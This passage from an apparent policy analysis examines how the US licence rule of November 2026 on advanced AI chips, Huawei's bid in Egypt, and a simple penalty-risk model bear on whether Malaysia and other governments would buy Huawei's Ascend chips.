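A prosecution would also carry risks for the United States. Microsoft and Google have large investments in Malaysia, and a case against Telekom Malaysia could push the government toward the Chinese suppliers that the guidance was meant to exclude. It would also test the presumption about how Huawei's chips were made, which BIS might prefer to avoid. A case against a bank or a small contractor would carry less risk and would still frighten others in the same business.

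Tariffs and licences are easier to use because the US government does not have to prove that Huawei broke the law. In November, BIS introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Malaysia (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), and officials could process those applications slowly. But outsiders would struggle to tell a punishment from an ordinary delay, so slow processing would do less to restore the credibility of the guidance.

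On balance, the American threat is more likely to shrink or delay a Malaysian order than to prevent it. The formal penalties fall most heavily on companies, and Telekom Malaysia may ask the government to cover its losses or let another body sign. Anwar's larger concern is a tariff decision, due within months, that affects Malaysia's biggest export market. He has good reason to put off any Huawei contract until the United States sets the final rate.

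## How the US licence rule of November 2026 changes Malaysia's options

Until November 2026, Malaysian companies and ministries could generally buy Nvidia's best chips without a US licence. On 19 November, a US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule began requiring licences for advanced AI chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Telekom Malaysia would now need a licence to build the Sovereign AI Cloud on Nvidia hardware. This makes Huawei's chips more attractive for the cloud, but the rule also gives the United States more power over Malaysia's private data centre industry, which is many times larger than the cloud project.

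### What the rule controls

The licence requirement for the five countries depends on a chip's destination. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), says the five countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sent there may end up with Chinese companies. The requirement covers transfers inside Malaysia as well as imports, so an operator that resold its chips to a local competitor would need a licence. BIS excludes chips going to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in the United States. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says this exclusion depends on monthly reports, which Morrison Foerster say the exporter has to file.

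A separate control applies to data centres anywhere in the world, depending on whom they serve. Chinese companies already needed a licence to receive advanced American chips, even at sites abroad, but they could rent access to them. The law firm Wiley (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, explains that BIS had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to export controls. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

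"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure BIS uses to rate chips:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

Nvidia's H100 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a rating of about 16,000, so 750 of them reach the limit. The newer B300 does 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations a second and has a rating of 54,000, so about 220 are enough. Large data centres hold tens of thousands of chips, so an operator could cross the limit by renting a small share of them to Chinese customers. Spreading those customers over several sites may not help, because BIS counts linked data centres together, according to Morrison Foerster. The control also applies if an operator takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt,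 which should spare part of the Chinese business in Malaysia.

The rule also tightens the checks that chip factories must make before producing advanced chips for designers in the five countries. Malaysia would therefore find it harder to avoid the licences by designing its own chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, not the bureau itself, with writing the rule. ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's official term for AI.) A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that they had never seen this happen before. The rule's authorship suggests that licences for Malaysia may depend on the White House's wider dealings with Anwar's government as well as on export officials' views about smuggling.

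### When each part took effect

| Part of the rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Licence for advanced chips going to or changing hands in the five countries | 19 November 2026 |
| Grace period for qualifying shipments already on their way | 30 days, to about 19 December 2026 |
| Licence for new chips going to data centres that serve Chinese companies above the limit | 19 November 2026 |
| Deadline for data centres that already served such customers to obtain a licence | 90 days, to about 17 February 2027 |
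| End of the public comment period | 19 January 2027 |

Under the official text, only data centres that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies get 90 days to obtain the new licences, and both Stan and Morrison Foerster read it that way. A Malaysian company whose Nvidia order had not yet shipped on 19 November therefore needed a licence at once. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, wrote instead that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales had the 90 days.

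The data centre control matters to Malaysia because, in the official text, it covers facilities anywhere that serve companies from embargoed countries. Johnson instead describes it as covering facilities in those countries.

Operators that miss the February deadline "face future export restrictions", but applying for a licence also carries risks. Morrison Foerster says the rule makes contestable claims about the legal status of earlier data centre projects with Chinese users, so an operator that applies could give BIS details of past business that the agency now considers unlawful.

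### Three buyers of Nvidia chips

An American cloud company with a data centre in Johor, the southern state where much of the industry is based, can import Nvidia chips for its own use without a licence. It would need a licence to serve Chinese companies above the limit, because the exclusion for American companies applies only to the five-country requirement. It is less clear whether a licence is needed if a Malaysian landlord buys the chips and rents them to the American company. Morrison Foerster's summary of the exclusion covers American end users as well as American recipients, so the sale might qualify, but a cautious supplier would ask BIS before shipping.

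A Malaysian data centre operator now needs a licence for every new shipment of advanced Nvidia chips, even if all its customers are Malaysian. The exporter, such as Nvidia or a server maker, would normally apply. The operator can keep running the chips it already has, as long as it does not transfer them or serve Chinese companies above the limit. An operator that does serve Chinese companies above the limit also has to meet the February deadline. A data centre in Johor owned by the Malaysian group YTL may be one such case. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) reports a New York Times finding that a company called Speedmatrix had run Nvidia chips there for the Chinese company Alibaba.

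The government's own cloud also needs a licence, because neither MCMC nor Telekom Malaysia has an American parent and the exclusion has no category for foreign governments. On its merits, the application should be fairly easy to approve. Malaysia would need only about 2,400 current Nvidia chips to match, on paper, the largest Huawei order estimated earlier. The chips would be in a state facility for sensitive files, where Chinese companies would have no reason to rent computing time. American officials could still object to Telekom Malaysia's Huawei network equipment and make its removal a condition of the licence.

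The government could avoid the licence by letting an American company own and run the cloud. This would be the easiest legal way to get Nvidia chips, but it would put the files back within reach of the US Cloud Act and so defeat the project's main purpose. An American operator could still handle less sensitive work, so the state system could be smaller and need fewer licensed chips.

BIS has treated Huawei's 910C as subject to US controls since its May 2025 guidance, so sending the chip to Malaysia arguably requires a US licence under the new rule too. In practice, Huawei would not apply for one, and it could ship the chips from China without help from any American supplier.

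### What Malaysia stands to lose

In the first nine months of 2026, Malaysia approved 86 data centre and cloud projects worth 123.5 billion ringgit, according to Mustaffa. That was 35.2 per cent of all approved investment and about 62 times the budget of the Sovereign AI Cloud. Malaysia would lose less than this if the projects failed, because companies may never spend the money and much of it would go on imported chips and servers. Even so, few other industries matter as much to the government's investment record.

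Tan's newspaper reported that Malaysia has approved 117 data centre projects, 55 of which were operating in November. The other 62 are the most exposed to the licence rule, since many of them have probably not received their chips. All 117 together could draw up to 23,500 megawatts, more than a thousand times the upper estimate of what a Huawei-based government cloud would draw.

No reliable figure exists for the share of this capacity that serves Chinese companies. A former manager of a Malaysian data centre project, now based in Shanghai, told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity signed for in South-East Asia "may not happen" because of the rule. He said operators may have reserved large amounts of electricity in advance, half of it for Chinese clients. His estimate comes from one anonymous person and covers the whole region. Operators may also have reserved the electricity mainly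 to lock in a price, so some of the capacity might never have opened even without the rule.

Lenders had begun to hesitate before BIS published the rule on 16 November. Teoh (2026) reported on 13 November, in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, that banking executives said about half of all financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centres had stalled. The rule cannot have caused this by itself, though bankers may have expected it, and a smuggling investigation was also making them nervous. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) notes that the industry already faced questions about financing and returns. Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy, told Mustaffa that financiers had become more selective but had not left. He expected projects that relied on Chinese customers or had no clear way to comply to struggle most.

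The rule poses less risk to American companies, which are a large part of Malaysia's investment base. The United States was Malaysia's biggest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about 60 billion ringgit across all industries, ahead of China and Singapore with about 38 billion each. If Malaysian operators cannot get chips while American ones can, American companies will hold a larger share of the industry. Malaysia would keep many of the buildings and jobs, but the government would have fewer local companies able to supply computing power for its own projects.

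BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the American export control system, and may put companies on the Entity List. Those penalties concern the diversion of American chips, so buying Huawei chips would not trigger them by itself. But a government that had just ignored American objections to Huawei could expect less leniency in a smuggling case. Congress may also add controls, because lawmakers want several export measures in the annual defence bill, according to *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026).

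### How the government has responded

Malaysia's main safeguard before the rule was a permit requirement. In July 2025 the trade ministry announced that anyone exporting high-performance American AI chips from Malaysia, or moving them through the country, would need a permit under the Strategic Trade Act and would have to give at least 30 days' notice. The requirement addresses smuggling, but it does not affect a Chinese company that rents chips in Johor and leaves them there. It also does not apply to Huawei's chips, because it covers only chips of American origin.

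On 12 November, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of high-performance chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). After BIS published the rule, he told operators to comply and asked Washington to clarify it. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the ministry was looking into alleged re-exports and would notify all 117 approved projects once the United States formally communicated the requirements.

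The ministry acted sooner in asking operators to cut ties with seven newly blacklisted companies, making the request on 24 November, the same day as the American announcement. The seven included Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation over the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips, and its subsidiary Speedmatrix. Tan reports that the ministry also pointed out that one of the three companies the Americans had listed under Malaysia was Indonesian and did not operate in Malaysia. The ministry said Malaysia "will not allow itself to be used as a channel to circumvent export controls".

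These responses require little of Malaysia and help it argue for licences. They also make a Huawei order more awkward, because the same ministry would have to explain why Malaysia enforces American controls on Nvidia chips but ignores them for Ascend. It would probably answer that Malaysia helps police American goods but decides for itself what it buys from China, which is close to what Anwar said in his November interview about dealing with both countries.

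### Scarcer chips and greater American leverage

Discussion of the rule has centred on smuggling and Chinese tenants, and no Malaysian official appears to have publicly linked it to the Huawei option. Stout and Azzam have argued that American restrictions push governments toward Huawei, but they were not writing about this rule. The rule's effect on Malaysia's choice therefore has to be inferred.

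Huawei would benefit most in a tender where delivery dates count. An American bidder could offer better chips but could not promise when BIS would let it ship them. Huawei could commit to a date, if it had the chips. A firm delivery date would strengthen Telekom Malaysia's defence that it had chosen the 910C on commercial grounds.

That advantage hardly extends beyond the government's cloud. Chinese companies rent computing power in Johor largely because they want Nvidia chips they cannot buy at home. An operator that installed Ascend chips would offer them something they can already get in China. Huawei also could not supply the whole industry. At the 1.5 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier, 23,500 megawatts would power nearly 16 million 910Cs, about ten times Huawei's expected output of all Ascend chips in 2026. Private operators therefore have to stay on good terms with Washington and have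 a strong interest in persuading Anwar to do the same.

Malaysia also has a financial reason to be cautious. If a dispute over Huawei delayed just 2 per cent of the data centre investment approved in the first nine months of 2026, the delayed projects would be worth more than the entire cloud. American officials could cause such a delay simply by not answering licence applications from Malaysian operators.

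However, this power depends on BIS granting licences. If operators expect a refusal whatever their government does, they have no reason to lobby against Huawei, and Anwar would lose little by going ahead. The exclusion for American companies also limits the pressure, because Washington would have to hurt American investors to stop all advanced chips from reaching Malaysia.

For now, Washington's leverage over chip licences probably does more to deter Malaysia from buying Huawei chips than the scarcity of American chips does to encourage it. The rule is only weeks old, operators are still waiting to see how BIS handles applications, and a Huawei contract signed before the February deadline would come at the worst time for them. The balance could shift later in 2027 if American clouds in Johor were receiving chips while an application for the government's own cloud went unanswered. Anwar could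 then tell parliament that Malaysia can use Nvidia chips for its classified files only if it hands the files to an American company.

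## What other governments would learn from Malaysia's choice

If Malaysia bought Huawei's 910C, officials elsewhere would want to know whether the chips worked well outside China, whether Huawei delivered on time, how the United States responded, and whether Huawei's bid had brought Malaysia a better American offer. They could see an improved American offer before Malaysia signed anything, but they would have to wait about two years for good evidence about the chips.

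### What would count as evidence

| Question | What other governments would need to see | Likely time after signing |
|---|---|---|
| Does a Huawei bid improve American offers? | Lower prices, faster licences or financing that Malaysia could not get before | Before signing, or within months for the next buyer |
| Does Huawei deliver? | The agreed number and model of chips, running by the agreed date | 12 to 15 months |
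| How does Washington respond? | Penalties, slower licences or tariffs that officials link to the purchase | Days for a warning; more than a year to conclude that nothing will follow |
| Do the chips work abroad? | Steady service for real users, with few Huawei engineers on site | 18 to 24 months |

These times are estimates that assume 12 months of construction, as Huawei proposed in Egypt in August 2026, followed by some months of ordinary use.

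Other governments would want to know how often the service went down, how many chips failed, and how soon Malaysian engineers could run a new model without Huawei's help. Malaysia might keep much of this private because the cloud is for classified files. An opening ceremony would be poor evidence that the chips work, as the Skyvast launch showed, and the officials who chose Huawei would have a reason to praise it. A second Malaysian order at full price would be more convincing than their praise.

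Delivery is easier to check, but other governments would learn more from a late delivery than from a punctual one. Huawei has a strong incentive to supply its first foreign government customer ahead of its Chinese customers, and it might not do the same for later buyers.

Washington's response would be the hardest to interpret. The United States is due to set a new tariff on Malaysian goods in early 2027, officially for reasons unrelated to Huawei. If the rate were high, other governments could not tell whether the chips were a factor. A formal case against Telekom Malaysia would be a clear response, but American authorities generally have five years to bring one, so six months without a case would be little evidence that none was coming.

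Other governments would need to know what the United States would have offered without Huawei's bid to judge whether the bid had improved the American offer. Egypt has come closest to testing this.

### Huawei's bid in Egypt

Egypt invited bids to build AI data centres for its government, and Huawei replied with a 102-page proposal. Al-Eqtisadiah's *هواوي" تعرض على مصر بناء مراكز ذكاء اصطناعي.. وواشنطن تتحرك*, an Arabic account of a Bloomberg report from 26 August 2026, says Huawei offered 1,408 Ascend 950 chips for a cloud that would train models. Another 600 chips, either 950s or older 910Bs, would go into two inference clusters.

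Pixel Magazine's *Huawei disputa centros de dados de IA no Egipto e agita Washington* (2026) identifies the newer chip as the 950DT. At September's prices in China, 2,008 of them would cost about $75 million, excluding servers and cabling. On paper, they would have the processing power of about 300 Nvidia B300s. The order would be just over half the size of the low estimate for Malaysia.

The Egyptian data centres were for the military, surveillance and other parts of the government. Huawei's partner was iFlytek, as it is in Brazil's supercomputer project. The two companies offered software that recognises people and vehicles using a national population database, and a platform that would show a whole city on one screen. One slide included the badge of China's Ministry of Public Security among its examples. Unlike Malaysia's cloud, the Egyptian project would therefore have tested Huawei as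 a supplier of surveillance systems as well as chips.

The State Department responded by approaching Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft about a rival bid. According to Al-Eqtisadiah, this may have been the first time the United States and China competed for the same government AI data centre. Egypt had not been a priority for American AI companies or for the Trump administration's AI diplomacy. A State Department spokesperson said the United States was discussing American AI with dozens of countries, including Egypt.

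Besides chips, Washington could offer Egypt faster licences, or attach conditions to them, because AI chips going to Egypt have needed US approval since 2023. Nobody outside the talks knew whether American officials had repeated their legal warning about Ascend to Cairo, or whether they would limit the use of American chips for surveillance. In early September the American bid still consisted of outreach to the three companies, according to theCUBE Research, a technology analysis firm. It told its readers that the terms Egypt accepted would "likely set the precedent for offers to your ministry next year".

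Chinese president Xi Jinping arrived in Cairo on 1 September for his first visit in a decade. Financial News' *U.S.-China Showdown Over Egypt Data Center* (2026) reported that his joint statement with President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi mentioned data centres and semiconductors, which could help Huawei's bid. But Egypt had reasons to keep both China and the United States interested. According to Fortune (2026), it sees its growing ties with China as a way to diversify its partnerships. Harvard's Belfer Center (2026) describes Egypt's approach as "strategic partnership without strategic alignment", but notes that Cairo still prioritises Washington.

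A week after Xi's arrival, three companies signed agreements in Cairo to build what they called Egypt's first sovereign AI data centre, using Nvidia technology. Vodafone Business will provide cloud services and bring in business customers; Cassava Technologies, a pan-African company, will run the data centre and manage the relationship with Nvidia; and Elsewedy Electric, an Egyptian company, will handle construction and power (Williams, 2026, *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy sign $1bn deal for Egypt AI data centre*).

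Egypt's communications minister, Raafat Hindi, presented the planned AI data center as a 200-megawatt facility costing up to $1 billion. The first phase would be 20 megawatts and cost $200 million over three years, according to Al Bayan's *مصر تخطط لإنشاء مركز لبيانات الذكاء الاصطناعي بكلفة مليار دولار* (2026).

### Whether the Nvidia project settled the tender

Egypt had not announced a decision on the tender when Thompson (2026) wrote about it on 8 September, the day the companies signed. By early December, no award or cancellation was publicly known.

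The two projects also have different purposes. Cassava Technologies' *Launch of Egypt's First National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Factory* describes a partnership with Vodafone Business that will rent computing power to customers and is expected to benefit government bodies, among others. Huawei had bid to build data centres for the state's own military and surveillance work. AMD and Microsoft, which the State Department had approached, were not among the companies that signed. Nieuws.nl's *Egypte zet stap naar eerste AI-datacenter met Nvidia* (2026), a Dutch version of Bloomberg's report on the announcement, mentions Huawei's bid as background but does not say that the Nvidia project replaced it.

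The idea that Washington won comes largely from Lee, writing for Alhurra. The US government funds Alhurra, so it has an interest in presenting the deal as an American success. Lee points out that Hindi met a US consortium of data centre developers between Xi's departure and the announcement. This was probably the meeting reported in Telecompaper's *Egypt meets Heka Data and US consortium over integrated data centre*, where Heka Data's chairman led the delegation. Heka Data did not sign the Nvidia agreements either.

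Huawei's bid probably did not produce the deal, because the companies signed only 13 days after Bloomberg's report, and agreements covering construction, power and cloud services usually take months to negotiate. American officials may have known about the bid before the press did, and Egypt's government may have brought the announcement forward. Either could explain the timing even if the bid did not improve the terms.

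The $1 billion figure is also a poor guide to how many Nvidia chips Egypt will get. If each chip needed 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the centre's 200 megawatts would power about 100,000 chips. At the B300's approximate price, those would cost about $4 billion. Either the $1 billion is mainly for buildings and power, or the centre will hold far fewer chips than 200 megawatts could power.

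Egypt may also wait a long time for them. Williams found no public construction milestones or customer contracts by 7 November. Cassava had promised Nvidia-based computing in South Africa by June 2025 but began installing it in March 2026. Huawei's 12-month plan was faster on paper.

American interest in Egypt grew after the bid. *Egypt and NVIDIA Prepare AI Cooperation MoU Covering Compute, Skills and Startups* (Whitehead, 2026) reported in late September that Egypt's communications ministry was preparing an agreement with Nvidia. In November, the American company Aedan Looking Glass and a Saudi-backed developer announced a $750 million AI data centre in the country's new capital, according to *US firms partner on $750mn AI data centre in Egypt’s New Capital* (XOL Africa, 2026).

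But Nvidia was also expanding elsewhere in North Africa. *NVIDIA Confirms Morocco in Two African AI Compute Projects* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that Nvidia had confirmed Morocco would take part in two AI projects, one near Casablanca. Huawei is not known to have made a rival bid there. It would be better evidence that Huawei's bid had helped Egypt if American licences arrived faster, or with fewer conditions, than they did before August.

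Egypt could still give Huawei the original contract. It plans to build five to seven large data centres over the next four to five years (Whitehead, 2026, *Egypt Plans Up to Seven ‘Mega Data Centres’, Targets Exports by 2030*), so one Nvidia project need not shut out other suppliers. So far, Egypt's case shows that a Huawei bid quickly gets the State Department's attention, but not that it gets a government better terms.

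### When buying is worth the risk

Suppose a government would save $100 million by choosing Huawei, and an American penalty would cost it $2 billion. If *p* is the chance of a penalty, buying pays on average when

*p* × $2 billion < $100 million

This is true only when *p* is below 5 per cent. At exactly 5 per cent, the expected loss equals the saving.

The figures are illustrative but within reason for Malaysia. Four extra percentage points of US tariff on all its exports would cost at most about $2 billion a year. A $100 million saving is generous, since it is about a third of the high estimate for the cost of all the cloud's computing hardware. A cautious minister might also want the risk to be well below 5 per cent, because voters would notice a trade dispute more than a saving on hardware.

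A Malaysian purchase would change other governments' estimates of *p*. Imagine a government that sees a 20 per cent chance that Washington is serious about its warning. It expects a serious Washington to punish half of all buyers, and a bluffing one to punish nobody. Its own risk is therefore 10 per cent, and it does not buy. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, gives these results:

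| What the government has seen | Chance that Washington is serious | Chance of a penalty for the next buyer |
|---|---|---|
| No purchase yet | 20% | 10% |
| Malaysia buys and escapes a penalty | 11% | 5.6% |
| Malaysia and one other country buy and escape | 6% | 2.9% |
| Malaysia buys and receives a penalty | 100% | 50% |

One unpunished purchase nearly halves the estimated risk of a US penalty but leaves it slightly too high. A second, perhaps by Brazil, would bring it well below 5 per cent. A single penalty would multiply the risk by five, because it would prove that the United States was serious. These figures depend on the starting assumptions, but if most governments expect Washington to do nothing, a penalty will surprise them more than the absence of one. This gives American officials a reason to punish an early buyer publicly.

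The table rests on the unlikely assumptions that Washington would treat the next buyer as it treated Malaysia and that the next buyer has as much at stake. A country that exports little to the United States and has no large data centre industry might lose only $150 million from a penalty. With the same $100 million saving, it should buy unless the chance of a penalty exceeds 67 per cent. It would already have good reason to buy, and Malaysia's experience would not change its decision, because even if Washington punished Malaysia, the estimated chance of a penalty would rise only to 50 per cent.

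The United States also has a reason to be lenient with Malaysia, because American companies have invested heavily there. It would have less to lose by punishing a country without such investment, so that country's leaders should not assume that they could do what Malaysia did without being punished.

Egypt, by contrast, could lose far more than the order was worth, because it receives about $1.3 billion a year in American military aid. Even if Huawei had given it $75 million worth of chips for free, a 6 per cent chance of losing one year's aid would have been enough to make accepting them a bad decision financially.

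### Which governments could use the lesson

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates would have the least reason to copy Malaysia, because they have obtained American chips by agreement. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) describes the November 2025 approvals of chips for the Saudi company Humain and the Emirati company G42 as part of a wider policy of "Compute Diplomacy", which Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025 had helped to establish. Microsoft also said in November 2025 that it would send Nvidia's most advanced chips to the Emirates as part of a $15.2 billion investment (Fortune, *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE*, 2025).

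The Emirates gained still better access in July 2026. Adeli writes that G42 and its cloud company, Core42, can now receive Nvidia and AMD chips without individual licences. Nobody has estimated what this status is worth. If losing it would cost $10 billion, for example, saving $100 million by buying Huawei chips would justify the risk only if the chance of losing the status was below 1 per cent.

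The Gulf states have kept their access to American chips despite other dealings with Chinese technology companies. Lee reports dozens of agreements in Saudi Arabia and the Emirates since 2018, many of them for surveillance and smart-city systems. The largest with a published value was a $206 million joint venture with the facial recognition company SenseTime. But G42 has already had to choose between Chinese and American computing equipment, and said in 2023 that it would phase out Chinese hardware to keep its American partners. The Gulf governments would probably watch Malaysia mainly to see whether Huawei was a usable fallback if a later US administration withdrew their access to American chips.

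Indonesia and Thailand are better placed to learn from Malaysia. Both now need US licences for advanced chips, as Malaysia does, and both want to attract data centres. They could compare how quickly BIS handles applications from each country. If BIS slowed down only for Malaysia after a Huawei order, they would have good evidence that Washington was punishing Malaysia, even if Washington denied it. If applications from all three countries went unanswered, the licence rule itself would seem to be the cause of the delay, and Huawei's chips would become more attractive to all three.

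Other governments may learn more from Brazil than from Malaysia. Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025) described the United States and its technology companies as pushing other countries toward a "binary choice" between American and Chinese AI. Brazil is trying to avoid that choice by planning two supercomputers, one with Huawei and a second that will probably use Nvidia chips. If it does, the second machine would need a licence under the November rule, so Washington could delay it while work on the Huawei machine continued. If BIS approved the licence, other governments would learn that one Huawei project does not prevent a country from getting American chips. Malaysia's cloud could not show this as clearly if it used only Huawei hardware.

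Countries with little access to Nvidia face a different choice. Africa has nearly 18 per cent of the world's population but only 0.6 per cent of its data centre capacity, according to World Bank figures that Williams cites. A government there may have to choose between Huawei's chips, renting computing power abroad, and going without. Buying the chips would then give it a computing service it might otherwise lack, which could be worth much more than a discount. In Kenya, an American data centre that the Biden administration had promoted as a model for the continent has run into trouble, Al-Eqtisadiah reports, while Huawei is courting the government with projects in areas such as education and health.

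Governments like Kenya's would care more about whether Huawei delivered, and whether local engineers could run the chips, than about how Washington treated Malaysia. Many would also need a loan, but they would learn nothing about financing from Malaysia, which plans to pay from its own budget. They also couldn't count on getting the same offer, because a person familiar with Huawei's approach told Bloomberg that the company's strategy in each country largely follows Beijing's diplomatic relations there.

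### Huawei's telecoms business as a guide

People who expect one Ascend sale to lead to others often point to Huawei's telecoms business. Pixel Magazine says the Egyptian bid follows the same approach that took Huawei from almost unknown to the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment. Huawei did win small contracts before larger ones. It sold equipment in Hong Kong, Russia and the developing world in the late 1990s, and in 2005 Britain's BT chose it as one of the suppliers for a new national network. BT was a demanding customer, and other European operators could ask it how Huawei had performed. In Egypt, Adeli writes, Huawei moved from basic telecoms work toward 5G and then to AI infrastructure.

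However, most of these customers were telephone companies, some of them state-owned, rather than ministries. It is also hard to know how much each contract helped Huawei win the next. Later customers may have bought for the same reasons as earlier ones, including low prices, large teams of engineers and Chinese loans. The state-owned China Development Bank opened a $10 billion credit line in 2004 to support Huawei's foreign sales. A reference customer can also turn against its supplier, as Britain did in 2020 when it ordered operators to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

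Malaysia's 5G networks are a mixed precedent. In 2021, the state-owned company Digital Nasional chose Sweden's Ericsson to build the country's first 5G network, even though Malaysian operators had used Huawei equipment for years.

Huawei got another chance when Anwar's government decided on a second network. The American and European Union ambassadors warned it in 2023 about the risks of giving Huawei a role. In November 2024 MCMC, the regulator now in charge of the Sovereign AI Cloud, picked the private operator U Mobile to build the second network, and U Mobile chose Huawei and another Chinese company, ZTE, as suppliers. No American penalty is known to have followed, and Trump signed the trade agreement with Malaysia in October 2025.

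The lack of an American response to Malaysia's 5G decision is weak evidence of what the United States would do about the chips, though officials in Kuala Lumpur may have concluded from it that they can ignore American warnings. The warning about 5G was diplomatic, while BIS has said publicly that using a 910C may break American law. The United States also had no licence system for Malaysia's data centres when Malaysia made the 5G decision.

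A first sale is also harder to repeat with AI chips than with network equipment. Mobile networks follow common international standards, so a phone works the same way whichever company built the mast, and an operator can try a new supplier in one region first. Ascend buyers have to move their software to CANN, and that work may keep them with Huawei, but it also gives other governments a reason not to adopt the chips.

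Huawei was also in a better position when it expanded its telecoms business than it is now with AI chips. It could buy American parts freely until 2019 and use TSMC's most advanced factories until 2020, and its 5G equipment was at least as good as its rivals' and often cheaper. Its AI chips trail Nvidia's by a wide margin, and it cannot make enough of them to meet demand in China. A government would replace AI chips sooner than a telecoms operator replaces masts and radio equipment, so Huawei would have to compete again for the same customer within a few years.

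The United Arab Emirates provides a direct test of whether Huawei's telecoms customers go on to buy its chips. Operators there run 5G networks with Huawei equipment and have dealt with the company for two decades, but potential buyers showed no interest when it offered Ascend chips in the country in 2025.
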